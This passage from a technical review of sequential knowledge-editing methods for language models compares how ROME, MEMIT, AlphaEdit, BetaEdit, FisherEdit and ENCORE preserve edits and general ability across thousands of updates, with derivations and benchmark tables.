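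Other methods have gone far beyond this budget. In the BetaEdit experiments, Liu and colleagues made 300 edits to Llama-3-8B with a history-aware version of MEMIT. Guo's rule, which multiplies the budget by the number of edited layers, would allow about 64. After the 300 edits, efficacy was 99.3 percent and generality 61.0 percent, while the share of neighbouring facts that the model got right fell only from 22.3 to 21.5 percent. Guo answers that methods reporting higher counts give up one of the formula's conditions, for instance by keeping edits in an external memory. History-aware MEMIT keeps its edits in the ordinary weights, but it adjusts for overlap with both ordinary text and earlier edits, a correction the derivation leaves out. K* is therefore best read as a rough guide to unprotected ROME edits, not a limit on what the layer can hold.

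### An estimate for layer 8 of Llama-3-8B

The quantities above are enough for a rough estimate for a real layer. Layer 8 of Llama-3-8B is one that researchers often edit, and its keys have 14,336 components. Suppose that someone makes n exact edits with ROME's formula, computes each from the unedited model, and adds them together. All the residuals have length 1, with an average cosine of a between them. The whitened keys have an average cosine of b, and the two kinds of cosine are unrelated. Every s is 14,336, which is the exact average for ordinary keys. Averaged over ordinary text, the squared disturbance is then

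(n + n(n − 1)ab) / 14,336

The cosines enter as a product, so a common direction does harm only if the keys and the residuals both have one.

A planner still has to choose how much disturbance to accept. One percent of the squared length of a residual is a strict limit. The BetaEdit results suggest that a model can tolerate much more, since Llama-3-8B still worked well after 2,000 edits with mostly different subjects. For 2,000 unrelated edits, the formula gives a disturbance of 14 percent. This is only a rough guide to what a model can tolerate, because the BetaEdit edits were history-aware and spread over five layers. The cosines in the table are examples, and a planner would replace them with measured values.

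| Planned edits | a | b | Limit of 1% | Limit of 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated facts | 0 | 0 | 143 | 2,000 |
| Refusals on varied topics | 1 | 0.01 | 80 | 400 |
| Refusals on one topic | 1 | 0.1 | 33 | 137 |
| Refusals keyed at a common last word | 1 | 0.5 | 16 | 62 |

The value of s is the least certain assumption. Liu and colleagues saw many edits fail on Llama-3-8B, which suggests that subject keys there may have a smaller s than ordinary keys. If s were half as large, the first row would fall to 71 and 1,000.

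An average over ordinary text is also a poor guide to how the edits affect the prompts closest to them. Suppose a question about first aid for poisoning has a whitened overlap of 0.1 with each of 33 refusals on toxins. The 33 edits would stay within the 1 percent limit, but the question would receive 3.3 times the change needed for a refusal. Computing the same edits as one exact batch would reduce this to 0.79 times the change needed.

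## Applying edits together or one after another

Applying a list of edits one at a time can ruin a model even if the same list works in one batch. The batch formula corrects for overlaps among all the keys. In a sequence, each update fits only the newest edit, and any damage it does to earlier edits stays in the weights.

### Two edits with overlapping keys

Let k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), two keys that overlap by 0.6. Let r₁ and r₂ be the residuals of the two edits, computed on the unedited layer. We leave out the covariance to keep the arithmetic simple.

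Adding r₁k₁ᵀ makes the first edit exact. It also changes the output for k₂ by 0.6 r₁, so the second edit only has to supply r₂ − 0.6 r₁. Adding (r₂ − 0.6 r₁)k₂ᵀ makes the second edit exact too, but this update reaches k₁ at 60 percent strength. The total change at k₁ is now

r₁ + 0.6 (r₂ − 0.6 r₁) = 0.64 r₁ + 0.6 r₂

The first edit has kept 64 percent of its own change and picked up 60 percent of the other edit's change. If r₁ and r₂ push the output toward two competing answers, the first edit's answer is now only barely ahead.

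Solving for both edits together gives

Δ = r₁ (1, −0.75) + r₂ (0, 1.25)

Multiplying this by k₁ gives r₁, and multiplying it by k₂ gives r₂. Both edits are exact because (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to k₂ and (0, 1.25) is perpendicular to k₁.

The joint solution needs larger weight changes as the keys get closer. For an overlap of c, both of these vectors have length 1/√(1 − c²):

| Overlap of the keys | Length of each vector |
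|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 |

Larger weight changes disturb other inputs more, so forcing two nearly identical keys to give unrelated outputs can do more harm than letting one of the edits fail. Two refusals with the same residual r don't have this problem. Their joint solution is r (1, 0.5), and the length of its vector falls towards 1 as the keys become more similar. Opposite residuals are the worst case, and at an overlap of 0.99 their vector has length 14. Storing a refusal therefore takes a smaller weight change next to another refusal than next to a similar request that the model must answer.

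Someone who has only the one-at-a-time formula could also apply the two edits again. Each extra pass leaves 36 percent of the error at k₁, so a few passes come close to the joint solution. At an overlap of 0.99, each extra pass would leave 98 percent of the error, so getting close would take many more passes.

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) recommends adding each new edit to a cumulative dataset and fine-tuning on the whole dataset in small batches. Fine-tuning is widely reported to fail as an editing method, which the paper attributes to how earlier work implemented it rather than to fine-tuning itself.

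### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* reports early tests of long edit sequences, in which CounterFact edits were made one at a time and no subject was edited twice. With ROME on GPT-J, almost every new edit worked until a breaking point, which came after as few as 100 edits in some samples and as many as 1,000 in others. Before that point, the model gradually lost earlier edits and neighbouring facts. Then a single update wiped out almost all the earlier edits and left the model unable to perform ordinary language tasks or take new edits.

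MEMIT lasted longer than ROME over the same kind of sequence. GPT-J lost about a third as many edited facts with MEMIT and broke after about 1,400 edits. The distance between the edited layers and their original weights grew slowly up to that point, then spiked.

The two collapses had different causes. The edit that broke a model under ROME also broke a fresh copy when the researchers applied it first. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. Under MEMIT, the edit that broke the model did not break a fresh copy when applied first, so the damage must have built up over the earlier edits. The ROME results are therefore weaker evidence about capacity than they seem, because one faulty update can break the model at any point in a sequence.

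*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on real changes to facts instead of invented ones. Its benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has about 506,000 questions and answers drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT collapsed after about 250 sequential edits. ROME and R-ROME, a revision of ROME meant to prevent collapse, also failed within the first few hundred edits.

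Since MEMIT had originally stored 10,000 edits, Thede and colleagues repeated the test with the first 10,000 edits and different batch sizes. The model stayed stable when all 10,000 were applied in one batch. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch worked well, but the model collapsed on later ones. Batches of 5,000 require only two updates, so a single large update that doesn't account for 5,000 earlier keys can cause a collapse.

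Llama-2-7B could already answer about half of the benchmark's questions before any editing. After the single batch of 10,000 edits, though, it answered fewer of the edited questions than before. The order of the edits can't explain this, because the model was updated only once. Part of the reason may be that several changes in Wikidata can concern the same person or place, but the experiment didn't test for that.

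### More evidence on batch size

*Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) held the number of edits fixed and varied the number of updates. It used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 200, 100, 50 or 10. Results got worse as the batches shrank, most steeply at batches of 10, which require 200 updates. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied batches of 20 edits to Llama-3-8B one after another and tracked individual batches. The first batch worked well initially but lost accuracy sharply as later batches were applied. New edits also became less effective.

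*Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* reached the opposite conclusion for Llama-3. When the researchers edited a single layer, one batch of 4,096 edits did worse than the same number of edits made in smaller batches in sequence. The batch formula minimises squared error on the listed keys and on average text, whereas benchmarks measure which answer scores highest, often on prompts that appear in neither group. Sequential edits can therefore have a higher squared error than a single batch and still get a better benchmark score.

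### An update that reproduces the batch solution

Edits often have to happen one after another, for instance when people discover a new dangerous request every week. Liu and colleagues show in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that applying edits in sequence can still produce exactly the same weights as applying them in one batch.

MEMIT's batch formula depends on the edits only through two sums:

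A = λC + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ and B = Σ rᵢkᵢᵀ, with Δ = BA⁻¹

A new edit with key k and residual r adds kkᵀ to A and rkᵀ to B. Call the enlarged matrix A′. The old B equals ΔA, which is Δ(A′ − kkᵀ), so the new B is

ΔA′ + (r − Δk)kᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of A′ gives the new weight change:

Δ′ = Δ + (r − Δk) kᵀA′⁻¹

Statisticians call this recursive least squares. The term r − Δk is the part of the change that earlier edits haven't supplied. The factor kᵀA′⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that earlier edits and ordinary text use.

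In the two-key example, with λ close to zero, this factor is (0, 1.25) for the second edit. The second update is then (r₂ − 0.6 r₁)(0, 1.25), which has no effect on k₁. Adding it to the first update, r₁ (1, 0), gives the joint solution exactly.

The sums A and B take the same space for ten edits as for a million. For one layer of Llama-3-8B, A needs about 0.8 gigabytes and B about 0.2. Storing the keys and residuals themselves takes less space when there are fewer edits than the 14,336 components in a key. Keeping these pairs also makes it easy to withdraw an edit by subtracting its contribution from both sums and solving again.

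When a later edit replaces an earlier one, the batch solution would average the old and new values, so anyone revising an edit has to subtract the old key-value pair first.

### Targets that move with the weights

History-aware editing also includes the earlier keys in A, but it fails after a few thousand edits. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, its update is r kᵀA′⁻¹, without subtracting Δk. However, if the editor measures r on the current model, r already excludes what earlier edits contributed, so the two formulas agree.

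The remaining difference is in the targets. Liu and colleagues compute every key and residual from the original weights, so each edit's target is the original output plus a fixed change. An editor that searches for the value on the current model usually starts from the current output, so its target also includes crosstalk from all the earlier edits.

An extreme case with a single weight shows how much this can matter. Suppose every edit has the key 1 and a target change of r, and ordinary text contributes 1 to A. In the first two methods below, the target change is relative to the weight's value when the edit is applied.

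| Method | Change after t edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Without history | t · r/2 | 5,000 r |
| History-aware | r (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(t + 1)) | 8.8 r |
| Batch-equivalent | r · t/(t + 1) | 1.0 r |

Every edit in this example is meant to achieve the same result, and the weight never needs to change by more than r. The first two methods overshoot because their target moves each time they get closer to it.

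### Bounds on weight growth

For whole matrices, Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Let C_r and C_k be the largest lengths of any residual and any key. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that protects ordinary text, and let α be a lower limit on how strongly the keys use every direction on average. After t edits, the norm is at most

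- ‖W₀‖ + t · C_r / (2√λ_min) without history
- ‖W₀‖ + (1 + log t) · C_r C_k / α with history
- ‖W₀‖ + C_r C_k / α for the batch-equivalent update

Without history, one update can change the weights by up to C_r / (2√λ_min), and this limit does not shrink with later edits. With history, A grows with every edit. By step s it is at least sα in every direction, which limits the update at that step to C_r C_k / (sα). Summing these limits over t steps gives the logarithm, because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows like log t. The batch-equivalent solution fits all the pairs at once, and its sum B grows at most in proportion to t while A⁻¹ shrinks as 1/t, so their product stays bounded.

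These are worst cases, and the last two assume that the edits' own keys cover every direction, which isn't true in the experiments. With 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, at least 4,336 of the 14,336 directions remain uncovered. While some directions are uncovered, even a batch solution can keep growing. If the keys are orthogonal and the residuals have similar lengths, its size rises as √t, and all three methods produce the same weights. The theorem is more useful for explaining why overlapping keys make the methods' results differ than for predicting what happens at a particular number of edits.

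The bounds also don't rule out a sudden collapse, because C_r and C_k can grow once the weights are damaged. For example, MEMIT's limit on a residual depends on the length of the current hidden state, so if crosstalk makes that state longer, the next edit may be larger. In the experiments, the weight norm under history-aware MEMIT rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as edits stopped working and sentiment classification accuracy fell.

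*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) also reports continuous norm growth on Llama-3-8B and limits it with a penalty in the editing formula. Other methods instead trim each update after computing it. Liu and colleagues added such methods to a version of AlphaEdit without history and gained only a few hundred edits.

### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested the batch-equivalent update with 10,000 edits, one per step, and gave each edited layer an independent target. On both CounterFact and ZsRE, an edit counted only if the new answer was the model's top choice. These are the results, in percent, for MEMIT's version of the update on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact.

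| Edits | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity | MMLU | Weight norm, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 |
| 2,000 | 97.6 | 53.1 | 10.8 | 72.5 | 177 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 |

In these results, efficacy fell by 7.5 points over 9,000 edits. The decline sped up somewhat towards the end, but there was no breaking point. On ZsRE, efficacy fell from 94.8 to 90.9 percent and generality from 89.1 to 84.5 percent.

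General ability changed little. The MMLU score fell by two points, but the scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions. If so, the fall is a difference of four questions and could easily be chance. Accuracy at judging whether sentences are grammatical rose from 71.5 to 72.0 percent, while accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 83.5 to 80.5 percent.

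The weights kept changing, with layer 4's squared norm rising by about 2,400 over the second thousand edits and by about 1,300 over the tenth thousand. Growth was slowing, but the squared norm hadn't reached the constant ceiling in the theorem. The norms of layers 5, 6 and 7 rose by much less, from between 177 and 182 to between 189 and 192.

Even an unedited model scores poorly on specificity, because its top choice is often some other word. On Llama-3-8B, methods that leave the original weights alone scored 21.6 percent at best, and a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8 percent after 10,000 edits, so nearly all of the low score there is due to the test rather than the editing. Liu and colleagues give no comparable figure for Qwen3-8B. Its score fell from 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits to 8.8 percent after 10,000, which means that more than a fifth of the neighbouring answers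 that were still right after 1,000 edits were lost by 10,000.

Other sequential methods did much worse. The table gives efficacy on Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, in percent.

| Method | After 300 edits | After 6,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| PMET, a variant of MEMIT without history | 79.7 | 0 |
| SimIE, which corrects another editor's updates | 98.8 | 0 |
| HSE, which is history-aware | 99.3 | 64.6 |
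| Batch-equivalent MEMIT | 99.3 | 96.4 |

At 300 edits, three of the four methods look equally good, so a short trial would give little evidence of which of them could handle a growing list of edits.

SimIE came close to the same idea in 2025, using a similar recursion to turn any editor's update into one that protects earlier edits. However, its derivation requires the identity matrix where MEMIT has the covariance of ordinary keys, so it doesn't protect what the model learned in training. SimIE did better on ZsRE, with 74.8 percent after 6,000 edits.

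### Rounding errors and dependent layers

The recursion matches the batch solution only in exact arithmetic. Computers round results, and a recursive method carries each rounding error into the next step. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of running the same update on Qwen3-8B with standard 32-bit numbers. The table gives their efficacy on CounterFact, in percent.

| Implementation | 2,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
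|---|---|---|
| Update both the inverse of A and the weights recursively | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Invert A afresh, update the weights recursively | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Recompute the weights from the original ones | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| One batch | 97.6 | 91.3 |

The fully recursive version lost ten points from rounding alone. The remedy is to keep adding to A and B but compute W₀ + BA⁻¹ from scratch whenever someone needs the edited model.

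This gives up the speed of the recursion. The fully recursive version made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in about 9 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary sequential MEMIT, mostly because it didn't have to invert a large matrix at every step. But a team that releases a new model once a week has to solve the system only once a week, however many edits arrive in between.

Exact equivalence also requires the keys and residuals to stay fixed. They do for edits to one layer, or to several layers with independent targets. They do not in MEMIT's original scheme, where a change to layer 4 alters the keys of layer 5. Liu and colleagues also tested their update with that scheme. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 89.7 percent with values computed on the original model and 93.8 percent with values computed on the current model, compared with 92.1 percent for one batch. On ZsRE, efficacy was 98.3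 percent with values computed on the current model and 91.3 percent for one batch.

A target computed on the edited model is therefore not harmful in itself. When layers depend on each other, it can correct for changes that a target computed on the original model would miss. Here the program still used all the pairs to recompute the weights from the original ones, which probably kept errors from building up.

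### Stability from running averages

Some editing methods keep working over long sequences of edits without reproducing the batch solution. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, attribute this to a step they call lifelong normalization. For each edit, these methods take the key and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which indicates how that output should change. They subtract the running mean over all edits so far, divide by the running standard deviation, and compute the weight change from the result.

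On Llama-3-8B, two such editors, UltraEdit and RLEdit, made 20,000 edits in 200 steps. Both collapsed when Ma and colleagues removed the normalization. When the researchers applied only the second half of the edits to a fresh model, those edits worked less well than they had after the first half. The earlier edits had therefore helped the later ones, probably because the averages become more accurate with more examples. Ma and colleagues prove that successive updates become nearly orthogonal and stay limited in size under certain assumptions, including that the distribution of gradients changes less and less over time. Their measurements are consistent with this assumption, though they can observe only estimates of the distribution.

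Group size still matters. RLEdit remained effective in that test with 100 edits per step, but when Liu and colleagues applied one edit per step, its efficacy on Llama-3-8B was zero after 6,000 edits.

*UltraEdit* (2025) reports the longest sequence of edits, with stable performance over up to 2 million. That is about 140 times the number of exact edits that one layer of Llama-3-8B could hold. The paper did not evaluate the edited model more broadly at that scale, so the result shows that the edits kept working but not whether they harmed the model's other abilities.

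Normalization may work less well for refusals than for facts. Subtracting the average removes whatever the edits have in common, which for facts is mostly unwanted crosstalk. Refusal edits all push towards refusing, so subtracting their average removes that shared push and could weaken them. Results on facts wouldn't show this because the answers vary.

### How much of the limit belongs to the layer

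The update rule caused most of the collapses in the early experiments. After 6,000 edits to the same layers of Llama-3-8B, efficacy was zero for PMET and 96.4 percent for the batch-equivalent update, so a lack of capacity could account for at most about 4 of the 100 points that PMET lost. Figures such as 250 or 1,400 edits describe particular ways of applying MEMIT, so they are not reliable estimates of what a layer can store.

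On Qwen3-8B, one batch of 10,000 edits produced the same 91.3 percent efficacy, 49.0 percent generality and 8.8 percent specificity as the sequence, so applying the edits one after another did not cause the slower decline that remains. Some of this loss comes from crowding in the layers, and some may also come from the setting of λ, which Liu and colleagues kept at 15,000 throughout.

The experiments didn't reach the layers' limit either. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit got 90.2 percent of 10,000 edits right on GPT-2 XL, where one layer can store at most 6,400 exactly. This fits the theory that a layer can hold many more edits when the right answer only has to score highest. But the single batch did poorly on WikiBigEdit, so the AlphaEdit result may not generalise.

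For refusals, a better update rule stops new edits from undoing old ones, but it gives no extra protection to a harmless prompt that isn't on the list. If an exact batch edit that adds refusals about toxins also pushes a question about first aid for poisoning most of the way to a refusal, a sequence of edits that reproduces the batch will push it just as far.

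## Protecting behaviour that should not change

A least-squares editor protects trained behaviour only as far as its formula accounts for ordinary keys. MEMIT gives these keys a weight, λ, which sets the balance between protecting them and making the edits succeed. Later methods forbid weight changes in some directions, limit how far the weights can move, or rescale each update before applying it.

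Published scores for editing methods often conflict, partly because papers use different tests. CounterFact's looser test only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, so a collapsed model that produces noise passes about half the time. The same model scores zero on the stricter test, which requires the new answer to be the model's top choice.

### Confining edits to unused directions

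*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces MEMIT's trade-off with a strict constraint. An edit may change the weights only along input directions that ordinary keys don't use, called the null space of those keys.

These directions come from C, the covariance of a sample of ordinary keys. Let u₁, u₂, … be its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions of length 1, and c₁, c₂, … its eigenvalues. Each cⱼ is the average of (uⱼ · k₀)² over the sample. If cⱼ is zero, no sampled key has any component along uⱼ. The projector adds up all such directions:

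P = Σ uⱼuⱼᵀ, over every j with cⱼ = 0

Multiplying a vector by P keeps only its component in the unused directions, so Pk₀ = 0 for every sampled key. An update of the form ΔP then gives

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ + Δ(Pk₀) = Wk₀

The layer's output for a sampled key therefore stays the same whatever Δ is. AlphaEdit drops the C term from the objective and minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K − V‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

Here K and V hold the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The last term penalises the size of the change. With R = V − WK, the solution is

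ΔP = R KᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

Suppose that keys have three components and ordinary text uses only the first two, so P = diag(0, 0, 1). An edit with key (0.6, 0, 0.8) can then use only its third component. Without the size penalty, its update is r (0, 0, 1.25), which adds exactly r at its own key and nothing at any ordinary key. For the key (0.995, 0, 0.1), the update would have to be r (0, 0, 10). Edits with keys close to those of ordinary text therefore need large weight changes, and the size penalty makes these edits weaker.

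Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100 and scored them with the looser test. RECT and PRUNE in the table are methods that trim MEMIT's updates. Scores are in percent.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, efficacy | Specificity | GPT-J, efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 89.5 | 16.2 | 83.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 98.6 | 63.6 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 72.2 |
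| PRUNE | 68.3 | 49.8 | 86.2 | 53.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 99.8 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit also kept Llama-3-8B's scores on six language tasks at the unedited level through 3,000 edits. With the other methods, these scores were approaching zero after 2,000 edits.

Specificity still fell by more than 21 points on Llama-3-8B. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the sampled keys. Those come from Wikipedia, and a neighbouring fact may have a key outside their span. A Wikipedia sample also contains few dangerous requests, so the proof gives little assurance that an edited model will still refuse them. Suresh and Hariharan found that long runs of AlphaEdit weakened a model's safety training.

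How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. In the same study, 2,000 edits in batches of 100 reached 99.8 percent efficacy on CounterFact with Qwen2.5-3B, and specificity fell by only four points. With Gemma-2-2B, efficacy was 45.3 percent on CounterFact and 0.4 percent on ZsRE. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalization step after Gemma's feed-forward block, which rescales whatever the edit adds. They also found that edited models with near-perfect efficacy wrote incoherent text, and couldn't determine whether the editing or the published code caused this.

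### Why the null space leaks

The proof requires eigenvalues that are exactly zero, and real covariances rarely have any. Fang and colleagues sample 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the 14,336 components of a key in Llama-3-8B. An eigenvalue is zero only if every sampled key is orthogonal to the same direction. Liu and colleagues note in BetaEdit that the covariance C typically has full rank, which leaves no null space. A sample of 10,000 keys would leave at least 4,336 eigenvalues at exactly zero, but the proof would then cover only those 10,000 keys.

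AlphaEdit gets around this by treating every eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. Liu and colleagues define leakage as the resulting change in the layer's outputs on the keys it was meant to protect, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖. A short calculation shows what controls it. For a threshold τ,

average of ‖ΔPk₀‖² = Σ cⱼ‖Δuⱼ‖² ≤ τ‖ΔP‖²

where the sum runs over the directions that P keeps. With τ = 0.01, a total weight change of norm 10 can leak an average squared change of up to 1, and a change of norm 100 can leak up to 100. One small edit leaks almost nothing, but the leakage can grow with the square of the accumulated weight change.

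The bound also helps explain why protecting earlier edits preserves general ability. Liu and colleagues prove that history-aware editing changes the weights less in total than editing without history, provided that no two updates oppose each other. A smaller total change reduces how much leakage is possible.

In a test of 2,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. MEMIT penalises a change along each direction in proportion to how much ordinary text uses that direction, while AlphaEdit applies no such penalty to directions whose use falls just below its threshold.

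BetaEdit restores that penalty inside the projection. It also computes the projector from a matrix that includes earlier edits:

A = λ₁C + Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ, over all earlier edits i

ΔP = R KᵀP (λ₂I + (KKᵀ + A)P)⁻¹

Here P keeps the directions in which A has eigenvalues below 0.02, and λ₂ is 10. Recomputing P takes a lot of computation, so the program does it only every 1,000 edits.

The next table gives efficacy on CounterFact under the stricter test, with one edit per update. All three methods are history-aware.

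| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1 | 0 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3 | 0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |

AlphaEdit failed on two of the models but clearly beat MEMIT on GPT-J, so leakage doesn't always determine whether the method works. Results also depend on the benchmark. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit still got 84.2 percent of 5,000 edits right on Llama-3-8B, but its accuracy fell to zero by 10,000 edits.

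BetaEdit preserved general ability fairly well. Llama-3-8B scored 59.0 on MMLU after 5,000 CounterFact edits and 57.4 after 10,000. It preserved neighbouring facts much less well, with specificity falling from 21.8 percent before editing to 10.2 percent after 10,000 edits.

Removing either of BetaEdit's two additions reduced efficacy on Llama-3-8B to zero within 5,000 edits, but history-aware MEMIT, which uses no projector, reached 87.1 percent. A projector built only from ordinary keys may therefore have reduced efficacy. The comparison isn't well controlled, because MEMIT used a λ of 15,000, while BetaEdit lost efficacy on this model when its λ₁ reached 10,000.

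### How little the default projector removes

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined AlphaEdit's projector for Llama-3-8B and found it almost equal to the identity matrix, which would leave an edit unchanged. This is because only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions have eigenvalues above the default threshold. Those few could still matter, since ordinary text uses them most, so *FisherEdit* also tested AlphaEdit without the projector. Efficacy, generality and specificity hardly differed over most of the range of size penalties tested.

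Setting P to the identity turns AlphaEdit's formula into

Δ = R Kᵀ (KₚKₚᵀ + KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹

with λ = 1 by default. This is ordinary least squares with protection for earlier edits and an equal penalty on every weight. It has no term for ordinary text. That would explain why AlphaEdit can work well for the first few thousand edits and then fail on a model where MEMIT, which keeps its C term, goes on working.

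The size penalty must be large enough to keep the updates stable, but its exact value matters little once they are. With λ at 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude and editing failed. At 0.001 and above, they stayed bounded. Between 0.001 and 1, the average of the three editing scores changed by less than a point on Llama-3-8B and by 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

Lowering the threshold so that P removes more directions raised AlphaEdit's specificity but sharply reduced its efficacy and generality. The edits also need the directions that ordinary text uses.

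Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit declines around 5,000 edits because the null space fills up. If P removes only a few dozen directions, more than 14,000 remain on Llama-3-8B, so 5,000 edits shouldn't exhaust them. Accumulated leakage is a more likely cause.

FisherEdit keeps the size penalty but makes it larger for weights to which the model is more sensitive. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the model's loss over 1,000 MMLU questions. This average, called the diagonal Fisher information, estimates how much a small change to that weight would alter the model's predictions. The objective becomes

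‖ΔK − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ FₐᵦΔₐᵦ²

where Fₐᵦ is the sensitivity of the weight in row a and column b. Each row of Δ has its own closed-form solution. If rₐ is row a of R, and Dₐ is a diagonal matrix of the sensitivities in that row, then row a of the update is

rₐKᵀ (KKᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDₐ)⁻¹

Preparation took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit's covariance and projector. Here are the results of 975 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, under the looser test:

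| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| Equal penalty on every weight, no projector | 99.9 | 91.0 | 72.2 |
| FisherEdit | 99.9 | 90.9 | 75.7 |

The middle row is probably the best evidence against the null-space explanation, because an equal penalty nearly matches AlphaEdit without any information about ordinary keys. FisherEdit's advantage is less certain. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the edits and repeated the comparison three times, its average lead over AlphaEdit shrank to 0.2 points in specificity but was 2.5 points in generality.

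FisherEdit preserved general ability better than AlphaEdit. After about 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit's scores had dropped noticeably on HumanEval (writing code) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), while FisherEdit's stayed stable. These tests don't show how FisherEdit would do after 5,000 or 10,000 edits, the counts at which the methods differ in BetaEdit's comparisons.

The sensitivity estimate may be useful for safety work because it needs little data. With 50 questions instead of 1,000, the average editing score fell by less than a point. Someone could compute the estimate on dangerous requests that the model already refuses, to protect the weights those refusals depend on, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

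### Limiting weight growth

A layer whose weights have grown contributes a larger share of the running total that all layers add to, so the other layers have less influence. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) calls this "importance hacking", because it helps the edits succeed by overriding the rest of the network.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the norms of the edited matrices had roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT. The feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1 percent of the summed lengths of all the blocks' outputs before editing, 7 percent after AlphaEdit and almost 40 percent after MEMIT. The five layers edited by MEMIT together accounted for 85 percent.

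One of ENCORE's two changes to MEMIT is to stop the search for a value as soon as the new answer is the most probable one after every lead-in, or a few steps later. MEMIT normally continues past this point. On Llama-3-8B, it gave edited facts an average probability of 0.77, while the unedited model gave the facts it had learned in training 0.49. Early stopping lowered the average for edited facts to 0.41 and probably shortened the residuals as well.

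Second, ENCORE adds a size penalty to the batch formula:

Δ = R Kᵀ (λC + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

With the settings for Llama-3-8B (λ = 15,000 and λₙ = 20), the new penalty outweighs the old one wherever an eigenvalue of C is below 20/15,000, or about 0.0013. MEMIT could make large changes in those directions with almost no penalty. Their eigenvalues are also well within the range that AlphaEdit treats as unused, so ENCORE restricts changes where a null-space method would encourage them.

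The table separates the two changes, again for 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and under the looser test.

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| With early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| With the size penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |

MEMIT's three scores near 50 are what a collapsed model would get. The size penalty accounted for most of the improvement. ENCORE also raised efficacy on Llama-2-7B, where MEMIT had not collapsed, from MEMIT's 81.0 percent to 92.6 percent.

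A size penalty doesn't help every editing method. Adding one to EMMET, which tries to make edits exact, lowered its editing scores without appreciably improving the model's general ability. Early stopping worked more widely, and raised AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3-8B from 72.7 to 88.4 percent.

Gupta and colleagues report that a model edited with ENCORE matched its unedited scores on six language tasks, including MMLU, through 10,000 edits. Each task had only 100 questions. At 70 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 4.6 points for one task and 1.9 for the average of six, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The edits clearly did damage nearby facts, since specificity ended at 60.1 percent and the unedited model scores close to 90 on this kind of test.

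### Trimming updates and protecting singular directions

RECT and PRUNE shrink the weight changes that the editing formula produces, without altering the formula. RECT keeps only the largest entries of an update and sets the rest to zero. PRUNE reduces the largest singular values of the accumulated change, which are the factors by which it stretches the inputs it affects most.

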